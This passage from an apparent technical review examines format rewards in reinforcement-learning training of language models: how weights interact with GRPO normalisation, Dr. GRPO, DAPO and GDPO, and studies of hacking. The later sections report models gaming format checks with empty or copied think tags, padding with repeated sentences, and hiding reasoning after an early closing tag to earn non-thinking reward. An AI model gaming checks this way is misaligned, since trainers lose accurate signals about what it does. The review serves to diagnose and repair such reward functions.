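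The best values of λ were 0.2 for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so right answers scored above wrong ones in every case. Jin and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter base model in more detail, using PPO. A small λ had little effect, and a very large one lowered final performance, apparently because the model overfitted to the format. Larger values also made the training reward converge faster. If the plotted reward includes the format term, this is weak evidence of faster learning, because a larger λ gives more credit for something the model learns quickly.

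The next table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven question-answering datasets. Each run with a format reward uses the best λ for its model size.

| Size and algorithm | Base, accuracy only | Base, with format | Instruct, accuracy only | Instruct, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
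| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 | 45.9 | 43.3 | 45.6 |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the format reward consistently improves performance, particularly for base models. The table shows a larger benefit for base models, which gained 4.0 points on average, compared with 0.1 for instruction-tuned models. The claim of consistent improvement is less well supported, since accuracy fell in four of the 12 comparisons. The format runs also had a slight advantage because the team chose λ from four candidates.

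The detailed sweep used the 7-billion-parameter base model with PPO, where even the best weight added only 0.3 points. In that setting, the sweep is better evidence that a large weight does harm than that a well-chosen one helps. The format reward improved the same model by 7.0 points under GRPO, but the paper doesn't show a full sweep for that case.

The team also tried rewarding another intermediate step by giving a bonus to wrong but correctly formatted responses when the search results contained the right answer. Of the three bonus values tested, the smallest, 0.1, worked best, but average accuracy still fell in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised the reward for such a response from 0.4 to 0.5, while a right one still received 1. Each additional reward for wrong answers leaves less to gain from getting the answer right,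 which may explain the drop. Jin and colleagues give a different explanation, that the accuracy reward already encourages good queries, and both may be true.

### Picking a rule and a weight

The sample taken from the starting model to decide whether a format reward is needed can also help to choose between a gate and a sum. The choice depends on how many of the right answers pass the format check. If 40% of responses are right and 38% are right and pass the check, a gate withholds credit from only one right answer in 20. If only 10% are right and pass, it withholds credit from three quarters of the right answers, and a weighted sum with flexible extraction is the better choice.

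The responses that fail the gate also need reading, because it may exclude a style that works well. Xie and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a starting model, but it often broke their format by writing Python. They removed system prompts and penalised some kinds of markdown, but could not fully stop the model from writing Python, and used a different one. Shao and colleagues found that the same model was most accurate on MATH-500 when it wrote code, so a strict gate could have trained it to stop using its most accurate method.

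A format reward weighted at 0.1 to 0.25 of the accuracy reward is a reasonable starting point. A weight of 0.1 is common in practice, and 0.25 matches the best setting for two of the three model sizes in the search experiments. There is too little evidence to call this range optimal. When most correct answers already pass the format check, a plain gate is simpler because it needs no format weight.

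The break-even weight can be estimated before training. Adding an empty pair of think tags to the end of the prompt and sampling answers from there measures the accuracy of guessing. Normal sampling gives the accuracy and pass rate of real reasoning. Easy and hard problems should have separate estimates, since an average can hide a group of problems on which guessing earns more reward.

The handwritten responses used to test the format check can also test the complete reward function, if they cover all four combinations of right or wrong answer and correct or incorrect format, and include a right answer with several format faults. Comparing their total rewards shows how the function actually ranks these outcomes. It also shows whether the answer extractor withholds the accuracy reward when the format is wrong, and whether format penalties can add up to more than the accuracy reward.

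## What the weight does once rewards are normalised within a group

The break-even weights above are based on average raw rewards. GRPO instead trains on advantages, and dividing by the group's standard deviation to compute them changes the format weight's effect. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the weight works roughly as intended. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the weight cancels out, so a format reward of 0.01 has the same effect as a format reward of 1.

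### Why the weight cancels

Suppose the total reward is the weighted sum $a + wf$, every rollout in the group is wrong, and a fraction $p$ of them pass the format check. A formatted rollout then scores $w$ and an unformatted one scores $0$.

1. The group's mean reward is $pw$.
2. A formatted rollout is above the mean by $w - pw = w(1-p)$.
3. The standard deviation is $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
4. Dividing the second step by the third gives the advantage:

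$$A_{\text{formatted}} = \frac{w(1-p)}{w\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The weight cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The same steps give an unformatted rollout an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and two have the tags, those two get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. An accuracy reward alone would give the same advantages in a group with two right answers out of eight.

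If every answer in a group is right, the correctness reward adds 1 to each rollout's reward and to the group mean, so the advantages stay the same. Likewise, if every rollout passes the format check, the format reward has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight.

The small constant that implementations add to the denominator hardly matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, used 10⁻⁶ in its code. If two of eight rollouts are formatted, a constant of that size would halve the advantages only if the weight fell to about two millionths. In the same group, a constant of 10⁻⁴ would reduce the advantages by about 2% at a weight of 0.01 and 19% at 0.001.

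The size of a penalty cancels in the same way. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a response with no code scores −0.25 and code that fails its tests can score 0. If a group contains only these two kinds of response, a penalty of −0.025 would train the model identically.

The format weight cancels exactly only if nothing else in the reward varies within the group. If a length penalty also varies, for example, GRPO scales the sum of the two small terms to unit standard deviation, but their relative sizes still matter.

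### A group of eight with mixed answers

Suppose that one of eight rollouts is right and formatted, one is right and unformatted, three are wrong and formatted, and three are wrong and unformatted. With a format weight of 1, the rewards are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.661, so the best rollout has an advantage of (2 − 0.75) / 0.661 = 1.89. The table gives the advantages for three weights.

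| Rollout | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted (1) | +1.89 | +1.84 | +1.74 |
| Right, unformatted (1) | +0.38 | +1.61 | +1.72 |
| Wrong, formatted (3) | +0.38 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Wrong, unformatted (3) | −1.13 | −0.69 | −0.59 |

Here the weight makes a large difference. With a weight of 1, the update reinforces three wrong answers because they have the tags, and does so as strongly as it reinforces the right answer that lacks them. With a weight of 0.1, it discourages all the wrong answers and strongly reinforces both right ones.

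A formatted wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever its reward, w, exceeds the group's mean. That happens when

$$w > \frac{\text{share of rollouts that are right}}{\text{share of rollouts that are unformatted}}$$

In this group the limit is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. If only one of the eight answers were right and half were still formatted, the limit would be 0.25. As the share of right answers falls to zero, so does the limit, and any positive weight is then enough.

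The format reward's effect on the update also varies between groups. Passing the format check adds the weight w, divided by the group's standard deviation, to a rollout's advantage. In the mixed group, this adds 1.51 at a weight of 1 and 0.23 at a weight of 0.1. In a group with no right answers, it adds at least 2 at either weight. A weight of 0.1 therefore gives a weak format reward on problems the model sometimes solves and one nearly nine times as strong on problems it never solves.

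Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when several rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Accuracy and format happen to be uncorrelated in the mixed group, so the format term's correlation with the advantage is 0.76 at a weight of 1 and 0.11 at 0.1. If all answers are wrong, the correlation is 1 at any weight.

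### Hard problems early in training

Groups without a right answer are common when training starts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), and at 1% about 92% do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to estimate that all eight rollouts would be right, or all eight wrong, 44% of the time. Any update from such a group comes from the format reward alone.

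These updates can be large. Bay and Yearick prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The same algebra applies to a group of wrong answers that differ only in format. If half of them pass the format check, this multiplier is 0.5, the highest possible. For a group with one right answer in eight and no format reward, it is 0.33. Training may therefore push the model harder towards the tags on a problem it cannot solve than towards the right answer on one it has just begun to solve.

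GRPO with a small format reward therefore makes the same update on unsolved problems as the format-only runs described earlier, one of which destroyed the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong: five are quick guesses in the right tags, and three are serious attempts that reached the length limit. Each guess gets an advantage of +0.77 and each serious attempt gets −1.29. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 does not change these advantages, even if 0.1 is well below the break-even weight.

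The effect can also be useful. If the formatted and unformatted responses reason equally well, the strong push teaches the tags quickly without a large weight that would distort the mixed groups. It also becomes less common as the model learns the format. With independent rollouts, 99% of groups of eight vary in format when compliance is 50%, but only 34% do at 95%. The remaining failures are still penalised heavily, since a single unformatted rollout in a group of eight wrong answers has an advantage of −2.65.

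*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the cancellation with a different small reward. Qwen3 agents earned 10 points for completing a task in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They also predicted what they would observe next and received a reward for improving their predictions, with a coefficient of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 at all three coefficients. These advantages are larger than in the examples here because the software normalised over as many as 200 steps. Every run with the prediction reward collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less, while a 4-billion-parameter model without it reached 49.5%. The collapsed agents predicted perfectly, apparently because they had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened.

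In one run Wang reduced the coefficient smoothly towards zero, but performance began to fall while the coefficient was still at 0.068. A faster schedule that removed the reward during the early period of improvement prevented the collapse, and that run finished at 40.1%.

A tag reward is less dangerous than this. Predictions kept varying between attempts, so there were always reward differences to amplify, whereas a format reward has no effect once every rollout passes. Wang also tried rewarding the agent's reported confidence in its predictions. That reward soon reached its maximum everywhere, and success stayed at 49.5%. The experiment is strong evidence that a small coefficient gives no protection in failed groups, but weaker evidence that an ordinary format reward will ruin a run.

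Groups with only right answers have the same problem. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that falls slightly with each additional token of reasoning. When all rollouts in a group were right, GRPO turned the tiny differences in reward into full-sized advantages, which diverted training from harder problems to small savings in length. The project removed the division by the standard deviation.

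### Three ways to keep the weight

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division by the group's standard deviation. DAPO's dynamic sampling skips groups in which accuracy doesn't vary. GDPO, a method from NVIDIA, normalises the accuracy and format rewards separately before applying the weight. The table shows the effect of each method at a format weight of 0.1, on the mixed group and on a group of wrong answers, half of them correctly formatted. The GDPO figures leave out its final scaling step.

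| Method | Right, formatted | Right, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted | All-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.84 | +1.61 | −0.46 | −0.69 | ±1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.80 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.30 | ±0.05 |
| Dynamic sampling | +1.84 | +1.61 | −0.46 | −0.69 | skipped |
| GDPO | +1.83 | +1.63 | −0.48 | −0.68 | ±0.10 |

All three barely change the ranking of rollouts in the mixed group. They differ mainly in the last column, where GRPO gives format ten times the advantage that GDPO does.

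### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO in their study of R1-Zero-like training, for a reason unrelated to format. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, which they regard as a bias. Dr. GRPO drops that division and also stops dividing the loss by response length. In their test, it made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same, but they rewarded only accuracy.

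Without the division, a formatted rollout in an all-wrong group has an advantage of $w(1-p)$, which cannot exceed $w$. In Wang's case, removing the division raised success from 1.0% to 51.6%, close to the 52.6% of a run that had neither the division nor the prediction reward.

However, a format reward that relied on the amplification may be too weak once the division is removed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the response had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. With standard GRPO, 76.3% of test responses had the correct format. Without the division, none did, compared with 4.7% before training. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it.

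The paper attributes the failure to instability. Another possible cause is the small range of the format reward, which could vary by only one point while correctness could vary by six. The paper reports no run with a higher format weight, which would test this explanation. Until someone tries it, a format weight that works with GRPO needs rechecking after a switch to Dr. GRPO.

Dropping the division also has drawbacks for accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with rewards of 0 and 1, it shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly three in a group of eight where one rollout's reward differs from the rest. The learning rate may therefore need adjusting. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division also speeds up learning, because it adapts the step size to each problem. In its experiments on GSM8K and MATH, the benefit was greatest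 in the middle of training and on harder problems. Similarly, in Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists as scale_rewards="batch". With a format weight of 0.1 and half the batch correctly formatted, passing the format check adds about 0.25 to the advantage in every group if 20% of the batch is right, and about 0.82 if only one rollout in 80 is right. If none is right, the weight cancels again and passing adds 2. Batch scaling therefore limits the format reward's effect least at the start of training on hard problems.

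### Skipping groups without variation in accuracy

*DAPO* (2025) samples extra problems and keeps only the groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, until the batch is full. This step raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, the largest gain of the five techniques the paper added one after another. Its reward had no format term. If it had included one, the same filter would have removed every group in which the format weight cancels.

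The filter has to use accuracy, as DAPO's does. A filter that checks whether the total reward varies would keep a group whose answers are all wrong but differ in formatting, and GRPO would still amplify the format reward in that group.

Filtering makes sampling take more computation. At 5% accuracy, only about a third of groups of eight pass the filter, so the trainer needs about three groups for each one it keeps. At 1% it needs 13. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many responses a stricter version needs if it keeps sampling the same problem until it has both a right and a wrong answer. If the chance of success is *q*, the average is $1/(q(1-q)) - 1$, or 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. The DAPO team says the extra samples need not slow training much, because the longest responses usually determine how long a step takes. With dynamic sampling, their run reached the same accuracy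 sooner.

The filter also shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty, because hard ones rarely pass it, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), the filter also strengthens the penalty for wrong answers on hard problems much more than the credit for right ones. A rare right answer nearly always has wrong ones in its group, so it would have contributed to an update without the filter, whereas wrong answers mostly come in groups that would have produced no update, and the filter removes those groups.

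Discarding failed groups mainly deprives the format reward of its early signal from unsolved problems. A base model that is rarely right and rarely uses the tags would have to learn them from the few groups with both right and wrong answers. In Wang's experiments, discarding the failed groups prevented the collapse but left success at 39.6%, about ten points below the run with no prediction reward. The filtered run discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, whereas DAPO would have replaced them.

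### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues designed GDPO because GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Take two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them −0.71 and +0.71. It does the same if the other rollout earns both. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size.) GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It computes

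$$A = w_a A_{\text{acc}} + w_f A_{\text{format}}$$

where $A_{\text{acc}}$ and $A_{\text{format}}$ are the ordinary GRPO advantages for each reward alone. It then normalises the result over the whole batch, which keeps the scale steady when there are more rewards. In an all-wrong group the accuracy part is zero and the format part keeps its weight. The batch step can still undo this if almost every group in the batch is all wrong.

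When each reward is normalised separately, the weight has to be applied after the normalisation. *MO-GRPO*, an earlier method, also normalises the rewards separately but then adds the results without weighting them. With this method, a weight inside the reward function cancels in every group, including mixed ones. In the group of eight, a formatted wrong answer would get +0.42 whether the weight was 1 or 0.01.

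The next table shows the tool-calling results for GDPO, averaged over five runs with four rollouts per question. Both columns are percentages on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
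| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO improved both measures for both models, but the gains were smaller for the larger model, whose format score rose by 0.6 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cancellation, because GDPO also changes how mixed groups combine the two rewards.

Other teams have found smaller benefits from GDPO, or none. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with seven rewards, including a format reward with a weight of 0.05. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was ahead by 1.6 points at 7 billion. Wang's version of GDPO avoided the total collapse but finished below the matching baselines.

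Separate normalisation can reverse the intended ranking. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are right, one of those four lacks the tags, and the other seven rollouts have them. With a format weight of 0.75, a plain sum gives the untagged right answer 1 point and a tagged wrong answer 0.75. GDPO first scales up the format reward because failures are rare. Before the batch step, the untagged right answer gets 1 − 0.75 × 2.65 = −0.98 and each wrong answer gets −1 + 0.75 × 0.38 = −0.72. The ranking reverses whenever the format weight exceeds the standard deviation of the format scores divided by that of the accuracy scores. That limit is 0.66 here, so a weight of 0.1 would preserve the ranking.

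*CorrGRPO* avoids this reversal by using a different denominator. It subtracts the mean from the summed rewards and divides by the square root of the summed correlations between the rewards. If only format varies, that denominator is 1 and the result matches Dr. GRPO's. The method had the highest average coding score at all four model sizes, 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO. The coding comparison didn't include Dr. GRPO, so the gain could come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

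### Changing the reward instead

Giving the format bonus only to right answers, a rule described earlier, removes the format signal from all-wrong groups without changing GRPO. The format weight still cancels in all-right groups, but every answer in those groups is correct.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this idea with a length reward, which gave 1 point to any response of up to 4,000 tokens. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between keeping a response short and answering correctly. The cancellation is probably not the main cause, since these runs already used dynamic sampling. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a clearer effect. On AIME, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, although more responses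 exceeded the limit.

For most projects, the sample taken before training shows whether any of this is necessary, based on the share of groups in which format varies but accuracy doesn't. If that share is small, ordinary GRPO with a low format weight is fine. If it is large, the next step is to compare the formatted and unformatted responses in those groups. If they reason equally well, the amplified format reward should teach the tags and then fade. If the formatted ones are mostly short guesses, a lower weight will not help, and the simplest remedy is to give the format reward only to right answers. A model that is almost never right would then get too little signal to learn the tags, so Dr. GRPO with a retuned weight is a better choice in that case.

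## How models pass the check with empty or degenerate output

The format weight and the normalisation control how strongly training reinforces responses that pass the format check, but not which responses pass. A check written as code can find tags and measure the text between them but can't determine whether that text is reasoning, so a model may learn to produce the tags with nothing useful inside.

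### The main kinds of failure

Xie and colleagues give the fullest list of such failures. They watched their model's output while training it on knights-and-knaves puzzles, and their early rules let the model earn reward in several unintended ways. The table illustrates six of them with invented responses to one puzzle, in which Ann says that Bob is a knave and Bob says that both of them are knaves. The right answer is that Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. THINK, /THINK, ANSWER and /ANSWER again stand for the tags.

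| Failure | Invented response | What the check leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the reasoning | THINK /THINK ANSWER Ann knight, Bob knave /ANSWER | Whether the think tags contain anything |
| Reasoning inside the answer tags | THINK Okay. /THINK ANSWER A knight can't call himself a knave, so Bob is lying. Ann knight, Bob knave /ANSWER | What the answer tags contain |
| Repeated guessing | THINK Both knights? Both knaves? Ann knight, Bob knave? Fine. /THINK ANSWER Ann knight, Bob knave /ANSWER | Whether anything supports the answer |
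| Irrelevant text | THINK Many islands have beaches. /THINK ANSWER Ann knight, Bob knave /ANSWER | Whether the text concerns the problem |
| Returning to thinking after answering | THINK Bob lies. /THINK ANSWER Both knaves /ANSWER THINK Wait, Ann told the truth. /THINK ANSWER Ann knight, Bob knave /ANSWER | How often each tag appears |
| Copying the template | THINK reasoning process here /THINK ANSWER Ann knight, Bob knave /ANSWER | Whether the text comes from the prompt |

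If a rule requires each tag to appear exactly once, in the right order, the response that returns to thinking fails and the other five pass.

Xie and colleagues also saw the model repeat the question in place of reasoning. Their list also includes right answers laid out so that the program couldn't extract them, but this is a different kind of problem because the model loses reward.

The team tightened the rules as new tricks appeared, and they call the resulting reward system "nearly unhackable". In the final version, each tag must appear once and in order, the thinking must include genuine reasoning, and the program must be able to extract the conclusion.

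The trained model was clearly reasoning, since it solved 67% of puzzles with eight people, a size it had never trained on, where a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Its responses also grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. The claim about the check is harder to assess because a regular expression can't recognise genuine reasoning, and the team doesn't explain what the program tested instead, or how often each trick occurred before and after the changes. Other projects have adopted the check anyway. *TongSearch-QR* (2025), which trains models to reason about search queries, gives −1 to any response that fails it and skips the main reward.

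### Why empty tags are cheap

If the check doesn't cover what is inside the think tags, a model that leaves them empty earns the format reward immediately and every time. Reasoning increases the reward only if it makes the answer correct more often, and it risks hitting the length limit.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) provides the clearest documented case. The models read two research ideas and predicted which scored higher on a given benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also gained or lost 0.5 for the think tags and another 0.5 for an "Answer:" label.

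The team trained Qwen3-8B on this reward with DAPO, without fine-tuning it on reasoning first. As training approached 24,000 steps, the responses suddenly became much longer and the rewards fell sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the prediction, and stayed at that length while the rewards recovered to about their earlier level.

The scores help to explain why models leave the reasoning tags empty. A well-formatted response earns 4 points if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. Suppose a response that hits the length limit scores −4, because it has no answer and fails both format tests. If the model is right 75% of the time without reasoning, responses with empty tags average 2.5 points (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2). If 5% of reasoned responses hit the limit, the rest must be right about 81% of the time for reasoning to match that average.

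Without the format reward, the figure would be 79%. The format reward therefore adds only slightly to the pressure against reasoning in this example, most of which comes from the lost answers. But it does nothing to protect reasoning, which is what its designers intended it to do.

Reasoning helped little on this task, so writing only nine tokens was an efficient way to earn the reward. The collapsed model scored 72.7% on the test set, while a version that kept its reasoning scored 71.4%. A model fine-tuned to output only the prediction scored 77.1%. The test counts a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right idea in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

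On knights-and-knaves puzzles, by contrast, guesses rarely succeed, so the accuracy reward itself favours reasoning. Models should therefore be most likely to leave the tags empty on tasks where a direct answer is nearly as good as a reasoned one, and in runs like the format-only one on GSM8K, where accuracy was not rewarded.

### When a check should accept empty tags

TRL's built-in function accepts empty think tags by design. This is reasonable for a general-purpose library because some models use an empty block to mark a direct answer.

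*When2Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly. A direct answer has the closing think tag immediately after the opening one. The training program starts each response in one of the two ways with equal probability, so a check that rejected empty tags would fail about half the responses.

*SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also uses empty reasoning on purpose. It trains models that take images as well as text, and its fine-tuning examples leave the think section empty for simple visual questions. Compulsory reasoning didn't help on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where a model that always reasoned scored 88.7% and one that never reasoned scored 90.5%. The model that always reasoned also used 4.7 times as many tokens. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, the model that always reasoned scored 48.7% and the one that never reasoned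 scored 27.6%. The scores without reasoning match those of the model before this training, so the training itself may account for some of the difference on MathVision.

A check should accept empty tags if the model is free to answer directly, and reject them if every response must contain reasoning. When a training set mixes problems that require reasoning with problems that don't, the simplest solution is to store the expected mode with each problem and apply the matching check. TRL's function needs an added test of what is inside the tags before it is used to train a model that should always reason.

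### Reasoning outside the tags in hybrid models

Hybrid reasoning models can either think first or answer directly. When an empty think block is valid, a model can leave it empty and reason in the answer instead. This is a problem because developers want direct answers to be short and take little compute.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies training that gives right answers a higher reward when the model doesn't think. The prompt supplies the opening think tag, and the program counts a response as non-thinking if it begins with the closing tag. In one basic version of the reward, a right answer earns 2 without thinking and 1 with it, while a wrong answer earns −1 without thinking and 0 with it.

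The classification depends only on the first token, so a model can close the think block immediately and then write a long chain of thought, with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In one example, the model produced a second closing tag when it had finished reasoning.

The reward strongly favours this trick. If a model is right with probability *p* when it reasons, open reasoning earns *p* on average and hidden reasoning earns

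$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

Hidden reasoning earns more than open reasoning whenever *p* is above 50%. It also earns more than answering without reasoning whenever reasoning improves accuracy, because both receive the non-thinking scores.

Gan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward and measured the share of non-thinking responses that contained words typical of deliberation. The average share across three maths benchmarks rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500.

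The remedy is a separate length limit for each problem. When the model thinks openly, it normally writes a clean solution after the closing tag. The limit is twice the average length of those solutions across the group's thinking responses. A non-thinking response above the limit scores −2, even if it is correct. If the group has no thinking responses, the limit is usually 1,000 tokens. With this rule, 0% of non-thinking responses contained deliberation words at step 100, 7.2% at step 300 and 5.1% at step 500.

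The next table shows the average number of tokens per response on maths benchmarks for this method and others used to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Protection against hidden reasoning | Non-thinking responses | Thinking responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | None | 5,876 | 9,712 |
| AdaptThink, default setting | One length limit for all problems | 2,281 | 9,104 |
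| Gan and colleagues | A length limit for each problem | 837 | 6,736 |
| Thinkless | Fine-tuning on about 2 million examples first | 402 | 8,761 |

On AIME 2024, AutoThink's non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as its thinking responses (11,976). The Thinkless figure for non-thinking responses excludes both AIME sets because the model never used non-thinking mode on those problems.

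A single length limit works less well because solutions vary so much in length across problems. A long deliberation over 1 + 1 can be shorter than a plain solution to a competition problem, so any limit is either too loose for easy problems or too tight for hard ones. A separate limit for each problem may also have a weakness, because it depends on the model's own output. If the solutions written after open thinking grew longer, the limit would rise and leave room for hidden reasoning, though Gan and colleagues don't report this happening. Counting words typical of reasoning could also miss reasoning that doesn't use them, although the low token counts suggest there was little hidden reasoning to miss.

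Models can reason in the answer even when no reward favours the non-thinking label. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, where the think block is empty, and a judge model found reasoning in the visible answer in 92% to 100% of cases. This measure is much broader than the one behind the 94.2% above, because the judge counted any chain of thought in the answer. The prompt in the paper's published example asks the model to reason step by step, so an ordinary worked solution would qualify. On MATH-500, however, Qwen3-8B produced only 646 words of hesitation such as "wait" and "hmm" in non-thinking mode, compared with 83,703 in thinking mode.

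An accuracy reward can bring out more of this behaviour. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three hybrid models only in non-thinking mode, using GRPO and two other methods. To estimate how much of the gain came from existing thinking behaviour, they measured the average difference between a model's activations in the two modes, then removed the trained model's shift along that direction while it generated answers. This eliminated 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain in nine trained models that had improved and moved towards thinking. Doing the same along a random direction changed almost nothing. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes a large part of such gains to easier access to the model's existing thinking behaviour.

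When the format requires an empty think block, a response can pass the tag check however long its answer is. If the aim is short answers, the reward must also depend on length.

### How often models leave the tags empty

There is no good estimate of how common empty tags are across published runs. In the run by Mule and colleagues, the collapse was complete. Xie and colleagues write that they "consistently observed" reward hacking under their early rules, but they don't give a rate for skipped reasoning or any of the other behaviors they list. Wu and colleagues considered short reasoning enough of a risk to set a 100-character minimum, but that doesn't show how often it occurred.

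Published results probably understate the problem, because a team that notices empty tags will usually change the reward and report the run that worked. But long, successful training runs on hard maths and logic problems suggest that models often keep reasoning even when the format check is weak. The documented cases justify testing for empty tags, but they don't justify assuming that every format reward produces them.

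The evidence for the other kinds of failure is also patchy. All six in the first table are documented only in the team's own list. The best measurements are of reasoning outside the tags, and they come from the work on hybrid models. Text that continues after a complete answer is also documented. *Ring-Zero*, for example, reports garbled output of this kind.

### Repairs and ways around them

*TwiSTAR* (2026), a recommendation system, does slightly more than reject empty tags. It gives +1 if the reasoning block is non-empty and at least 20 characters long, and −1 otherwise. A model could satisfy this rule every time with a fixed sentence such as "I will now solve it.", which has exactly 20 characters. If the count includes the tags, which take up 15, a five-letter word is enough. No one has reported a model exploiting this rule.

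Models have got around minimum length requirements. After their model stopped reasoning, Mule and colleagues penalized responses under 600 characters and increased the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The new model filled the space by repeating three or four sentences before giving its prediction, so its responses were longer but no more informative.

A penalty for repetition would catch identical sentences, but the model could reword them. A minimum number of lines is even weaker, since blank lines or one word per line may satisfy it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited its trained model for such padding. Any minimum length also penalises good short reasoning. For example, "12 × 3 = 36" is complete working for an easy problem but has only 11 characters.

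Enforcing the order and number of tags stops a model from answering first and reasoning later, or from giving several tagged answers so that the checker might accept one. It doesn't restrict what the tags contain, so a model can still put its reasoning inside the answer tags, where a lenient extractor may find the right answer at the end. On tasks with simple answers, requiring the answer block to contain only a number, or only a list of names and roles, prevents this. The model can then leave out the reasoning altogether, so this rule works best together with a test of the think section.

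A ban on exact placeholder text is easy to evade, perhaps even by accident. The prompt that Xie and colleagues published has "reasoning process here" between the think tags, but they report seeing "thinking process here". If the prompt was the same at the time, a ban on its exact wording would have missed the behaviour that led to the ban.

A broader test could measure how much of the reasoning overlaps with the prompt, which would also catch a repeated question. But many good solutions begin by restating the problem, so the threshold has to allow for that. Paraphrased text would presumably still pass. A simpler precaution is to describe the format in the prompt without including a phrase the model can copy.

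Giving the format reward only when the answer is right removes the reward for wrong answers in well-formed tags, but a lucky guess with empty reasoning tags still earns the full reward. This helps less when guesses are more likely to succeed. A knights-and-knaves puzzle with *n* people has $2^n$ possible answers. With three people, a random guess is right 12.5% of the time, and eight guesses have about a 66% chance of including a right one. With seven people, the chance for eight guesses falls to about 6%.

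When a question has only two options, random guesses are right half the time, so the gate gives little protection. It would have done little to stop the nine-token model, whose predictions were about as accurate as those of the version that reasoned. Shu and colleagues made guessing less effective by converting multiple-choice questions to free-response ones, which is a good first step wherever the task allows it.

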